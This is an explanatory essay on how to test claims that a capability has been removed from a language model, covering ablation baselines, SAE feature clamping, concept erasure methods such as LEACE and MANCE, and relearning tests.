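Ablating a component during a run changes activations, not weights, so it can't support the claim that a capability has been removed. The capability returns when the researcher stops intervening. An engineer can make the ablation permanent by deleting the component, but that removes only what the component's weights held.

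### Removing a circuit and keeping only a circuit

A necessity test replaces a circuit and checks whether the prediction changes, while a sufficiency test keeps the circuit and replaces everything else. Oskin ran both tests on a model the size of GPT-2 Small. He had found the circuits by splitting the predicted token's logit into positive and negative contributions from 46,080 components, each a neuron or one coordinate of an attention head's output.

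| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit replaced: predictions that changed | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Everything else replaced: predictions that survived | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Replacing the circuit with any of the three values gives results within seven points of each other. Replacing everything else with zero makes the same circuits look partly sufficient, but using either of the other two values makes them look almost useless.

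The first test alters a small part of the network, while the second alters nearly all of it. Suppose the predicted token leads its nearest rival by 2 logits, because the circuit adds 5 to the lead and all other components together subtract 3. Over ordinary text, the circuit adds 1 to this lead on average and the rest subtracts 6. On one randomly drawn input, the circuit adds 0 and the rest subtracts 8. If later components don't respond to the changes, the lead becomes:

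| Replacement | Circuit replaced | Everything else replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Mean | 1 − 3 = −2 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Resample | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

Without the circuit's contribution of 5, the token loses its lead under all three values. The circuit alone preserves the prediction only when the value is zero, and the token's lead is then larger than in the intact model.

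Oskin gives this explanation for his own result. In his model, the contributions that push against the predicted token add up to about twenty times the net contribution in its favour. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes those opposing contributions. The mean and resampled values come from other text, so they favour tokens that fit that text, which Li and Janson would count as spoofing. This is probably part of why they do badly. The 33% score may therefore overstate how well the circuit works, and the 3% score may understate it.

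Zeroing components can also make the circuit look responsible for predictions that need no circuit. When Oskin zeroed every component at the position being predicted, the model still gave the same token 12% of the time, because the token embedding was enough. He excluded these cases, then searched for the smallest set of components that could reproduce each remaining prediction with all the others at zero. The median set had eight components. Eight random components reproduced none of 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors reproduced 7%.

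He also tried a nonzero background, a fixed linear estimate of what each layer normally adds to the state it receives. A simpler search found small sufficient sets under both backgrounds, with a median of 18 components under this one and 16 under zeros. The sets were selected separately for each background, so this doesn't show that any one set works under both.

The sets aren't unique either. When Oskin started the search from random components, it usually succeeded again, and about a fifth of the time the new set shared no components with the original. Removing one set may therefore leave the answer unchanged, as with backup heads.

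### Necessary for one task or for every task

The replacement value often matters little when a researcher replaces only a few components, as with the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B discussed earlier. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* used school math problems from GSM8K to find these heads, then tested the model without them on other tasks.

| Change in accuracy, percentage points | Zero | Mean |
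|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 | −36.3 |
| A separate arithmetic test | −60.2 | −55.4 |
| Average of four general tests | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only 6.0 points on average. Zeroing the five chosen heads also lowered the score on a second test and barely affected other abilities. These results are good evidence that the model needs the chosen heads for arithmetic, but they don't show that those heads contain the whole ability. In preliminary experiments, keeping the heads for a task and zeroing most others gave poor results.

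Many circuits are not this selective. In their study of circuits for six tasks, Li and Subramani also measured what they call the specificity gap, which is how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is zeroed than when the circuits for other tasks are zeroed. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find the circuits. For example, zeroing the circuit for addition lowered performance on a science quiz about as much as zeroing the quiz's own circuit did.

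This is because these circuits share many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of those are whole MLP blocks. Li and Subramani also zeroed random sets with the same number and types of components, and for most tasks, zeroing the real circuit did more damage. That control shows that a circuit matters, but not that it matters to one task in particular.

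Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. Removing these recurring neurons can harm the task selectively while leaving in place most of the neurons the model uses on a given question. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

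A benchmark score can also fall because the model can no longer handle the format. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B whose removal seems to have this effect. Zeroing one such head lowered scores on both a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and the general MMLU test to about 25%, the level of guessing among four options, but left scores on other language tests largely unchanged. The paper suggests that such a head supports answering knowledge-based multiple-choice questions in general. A researcher who tested only the hazardous questions could have concluded that the model had lost dangerous knowledge.

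### Driving a feature below zero

SAE features seem to offer a more precise way to remove knowledge, because a researcher can choose features that respond to the subject. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

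One feature in Gemma 2B responds to text about evolution and natural selection. Researchers set this feature to a series of values on a question where it was active.

| Value of the feature | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Right answer, with a probability above 99% |
| −5 | Little change |
| −10 to −15 | Probability shifts towards one wrong answer |
| About −20 | The wrong answer, with a probability above 99% |

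The result with the feature set to zero counts against the claim that the feature was necessary. The feature may represent the topic but not the fact, or other features may represent the same information.

Setting the feature's coefficient to −20 does more than turn the feature off. In an ordinary run, the coefficient is never negative, and its highest value on the benchmark was about 11. Suppose its value on this question is 8. Setting it to 0 subtracts 8 times the feature's direction from the residual stream, while setting it to −20 subtracts 28 times that direction, which is 3.5 times as much. Later layers then receive a strong signal pointing away from the concept, which no ordinary value of the coefficient could produce.

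The model's response also looks more like interference than missing knowledge. A model that lacked the knowledge should spread its probability over the four options, but this one put nearly all of it on a single wrong option. It still answered correctly in 5 of the 24 possible orders of the options.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction mattered by keeping the same triggers but pushing the stream along the directions of random features. In Gemma 2 2B, these directions removed far fewer correct answers than the original ones and did more harm to general text prediction. In Gemma 2B, they worked about as well as the original ones, so the loss of correct answers there may have had little to do with what the features represent.

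Farrell and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B fail a large share of the questions by clamping 10 to 20 features. The side effects were similar to or worse than those of RMU, an existing method that fine-tunes the weights to disrupt a model's activations on hazardous text. They state that their method changes only the output and leaves the knowledge in the weights.

### Clamping only when the subject comes up

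Later methods reduce the side effects by first checking whether a prompt concerns the subject. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, measure the share of tokens in a prompt on which any of the selected features is active. If that share is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts, they set all the selected features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise, they leave the model unchanged.

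They tested Gemma 2 2B on questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. They chose settings that preserved at least 99% of its correct answers on unrelated subjects.

| Method | Biology answers still correct | Unrelated answers still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp wherever a feature is active | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Clamp only in flagged prompts | 29.6% | 99.3% |

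Guessing would give 25%, so the third method almost eliminates the behaviour on this test. But different tests of the same edit can give different results. When Muhamed and colleagues tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, its score for answering questions about them fell by 95%, but its score for reproducing passages word for word fell by only 45%. A test for detectable traces of the books also indicated too little forgetting.

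In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tested two conditional clamps on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. One clamps five biology features. The other uses ten biology features only as a trigger and clamps a feature automatically labeled as related to refusing requests.

| Change | Hazardous biology accuracy | General accuracy |
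|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Biology features set to −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal feature set to −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The refusal clamp brought biology accuracy closest to guessing, although it didn't alter the biology features. It also had the largest side effect, a loss of 3.6 points on general questions. If clamping a feature with no apparent connection to biology can stop the correct answers, then losing those answers isn't evidence that the clamped feature held the knowledge. Clamping a random feature at −500 with the same trigger would show whether the effect depends on the refusal feature or whether any disruption of that size would cause it.

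Conditional clamping disturbs the model's computation only when a detector is triggered. Otherwise, the model runs exactly as it did before, with all its knowledge, so the side effects are small but the method supports only the first of the four claims. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the developer keeping control of the weights.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

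Concept erasure tries to make the third claim true. The researcher edits activation vectors so that a classifier can no longer recover a concept from them, while trying to preserve everything else. This also requires a resting value, because the edited vectors still need some value along the direction that carried the concept.

Suppose class A has the vector (10, 1) and class B has (6, 1), so only the first coordinate distinguishes them. One can set that coordinate to zero or to its mean, 8.

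| Vectors | Class A | Class B | Second coordinate after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 1) | (6, 1) | 0.14 in A, 0.23 in B |
| First coordinate set to zero | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| First coordinate set to its mean | (8, 1) | (8, 1) | 0.18 |

Setting the first coordinate to zero and replacing it with its mean both make the classes identical, so no classifier can tell them apart. But zeroing moves the vectors by 10 and 6, while using the mean moves each by only 2. After normalisation, zeroing also makes the second coordinate six to ten times as large, although that coordinate had nothing to do with the concept.

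LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the second approach. It removes the linear signal that comes from differences between the class means and leaves the overall mean unchanged. In this example, it would set the first coordinate to 8. When coordinates are correlated, it also accounts for the correlations so that the vectors move as little as possible.

A concept can remain even when the class means are equal. Suppose the second coordinate is 3 or −3 in class A and 1 or −1 in class B, with both values equally likely. Its mean is zero in both classes, so LEACE doesn't change it. A linear classifier can't use it to separate the classes, but a nonlinear classifier can separate them perfectly from its absolute value.

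Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to remove this nonlinear information as well. They start from the idea that natural activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that edits along this surface do less damage. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. For each vector, find the direction that would most change this prediction.
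3. Find the nearest natural vectors and the main directions in which they differ from one another.
4. Keep only the part of the concept direction that lies along those natural directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
5. Move the vector along the result, by no more than a set fraction of its distance to its natural neighbours.

The method retrains the network every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can leave a weaker one that a new network would find. The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the largest difference in how the two classes vary, as in the example with 3 and 1.

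In the text experiments, the edit subtracted on average about 29 times a vector's component along the chosen direction. This moves the vector well past zero along that direction, and the edit isn't designed to stop at zero or the mean. The vector's natural neighbours limit each step, and the researchers choose which of the edited versions to report based on a classifier's success.

The tests covered three concepts (gender, safety and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in the middle layers of 13 language models, for 39 settings in all. Leakage in the table is a newly trained classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. Each column has a limit on how much accuracy a control concept, such as a person's profession, could lose. Each average covers only the settings in which the method stayed within that limit, and the number of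 those settings is in brackets.

| Method | Limit of 1 point | Limit of 3 points | Limit of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold restriction | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) | 9.8 (33) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (39) |

After LEACE, a nonlinear classifier can still recover a good deal of information, which LEACE wasn't designed to prevent. The unrestricted version of MANCE leaked more information than the standard version and exceeded the damage limits more often, which supports the idea of staying near natural activations. MANCE is slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes for one concept compared with a few seconds.

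Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements with one kind of classifier, not as a guarantee that nobody could recover the concept. They also measured damage only to the control concepts they had chosen. Because they tested the edited vectors with classifiers, the results don't show what a model would do with those vectors. Later layers could recompute the concept from other token positions, where the information might remain.

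### Whether the weights still hold it

A small study of code generation shows how hard it can be to draw conclusions about weights from activations. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) examined models that had learned to write insecure code and chose four SAE features that were unusually active when the models wrote it. Setting these features to zero while the model wrote left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the same features held at zero reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability.

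Enkhbayar concludes that the behaviour was spread across many pathways in the weights and that retraining forced the model to use others. But doubling the four features, or multiplying them by five, didn't significantly change the behaviour either. A simpler explanation is that these features had little influence on it and that the fine-tuning itself made the difference. Fine-tuning the model in the same way with four random features held at zero, or with none, would distinguish between these explanations.

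A relearning test gives more direct evidence about the weights. The researcher briefly trains the edited model on the removed material and sees how quickly the capability returns. Muhamed and colleagues did this for ten passes through the hazardous biology questions. The RMU model soon recovered, and eventually scored higher than the original model did after the same training. Accuracy rose gradually when the conditional clamp was applied only after training, but stayed near chance for about six passes before starting to recover when the clamp was active during training. Muhamed and colleagues don't claim that their method removes the knowledge completely.

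These results are hard to interpret because the researchers trained the models on the test questions. A model that had never known the answers would also learn them this way, so a rising score doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. A slow rise doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone either, because an active clamp can interfere with learning as well as answering.

It would help to retrain the edited model on half of the removed facts and test it on the other half, which can't be inferred from the first. If accuracy on the second half rises from 25% to 60%, and a model that never learned those facts stays near 25% after the same training, the edited model's weights must still have held them. If the edited model also stays near 25%, that supports the fourth claim, though a different kind of retraining might still bring the facts back.

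### What a sound claim would report

A report that a capability has been removed should specify which of the four claims it makes and give results for several replacement values. Using several values matters most for a claim of sufficiency, where Oskin's results ranged from 33% to 3%. If replacing with zero and with the mean gives similar results, as it does for the five mathematics heads, readers need not worry that the result depends on the resting value. If the results differ, the report should specify which text and positions the mean came from.

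Random controls should match the removed components in number, type and, where possible, depth. For a clamp, the control should be a different feature pushed equally far. Components chosen for another task, such as the trivia heads in the study by Park and colleagues, make a more demanding control. In the smaller model, zeroing the trivia heads reduced every score to 0, while zeroing the heads linked to reasoning lowered the score on one mathematics competition only from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of one problem out of 30. Without the trivia heads for comparison, that small drop might have been mistaken for evidence that the reasoning heads were special. In the larger model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3.

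Small samples can even reverse the result of a comparison. Oskin tested whether adding the components that feed a circuit would preserve more predictions than adding the same number of other strong contributors. The feeding components preserved more when tested on 28 predictions (54% versus 32%), but fewer when tested on 150 (60% versus 65%).

The report should also cover backup components. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a prediction, the prediction's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of what they had contributed, because the remaining components changed their outputs. A researcher can look for backup components by ranking importance again after the first removal, removing whatever is now important, and repeating until further removals do no more than matched random ones. If the behaviour survives, the original components weren't necessary for it. If it stops only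 after many rounds, the report should include what else the model lost.

Other evidence cannot replace a relearning test when the claim is that a capability has been removed from a model's weights. A report of the test should state the amount of retraining, the results on material left out of the retraining, and the results for a model that never had the capability.
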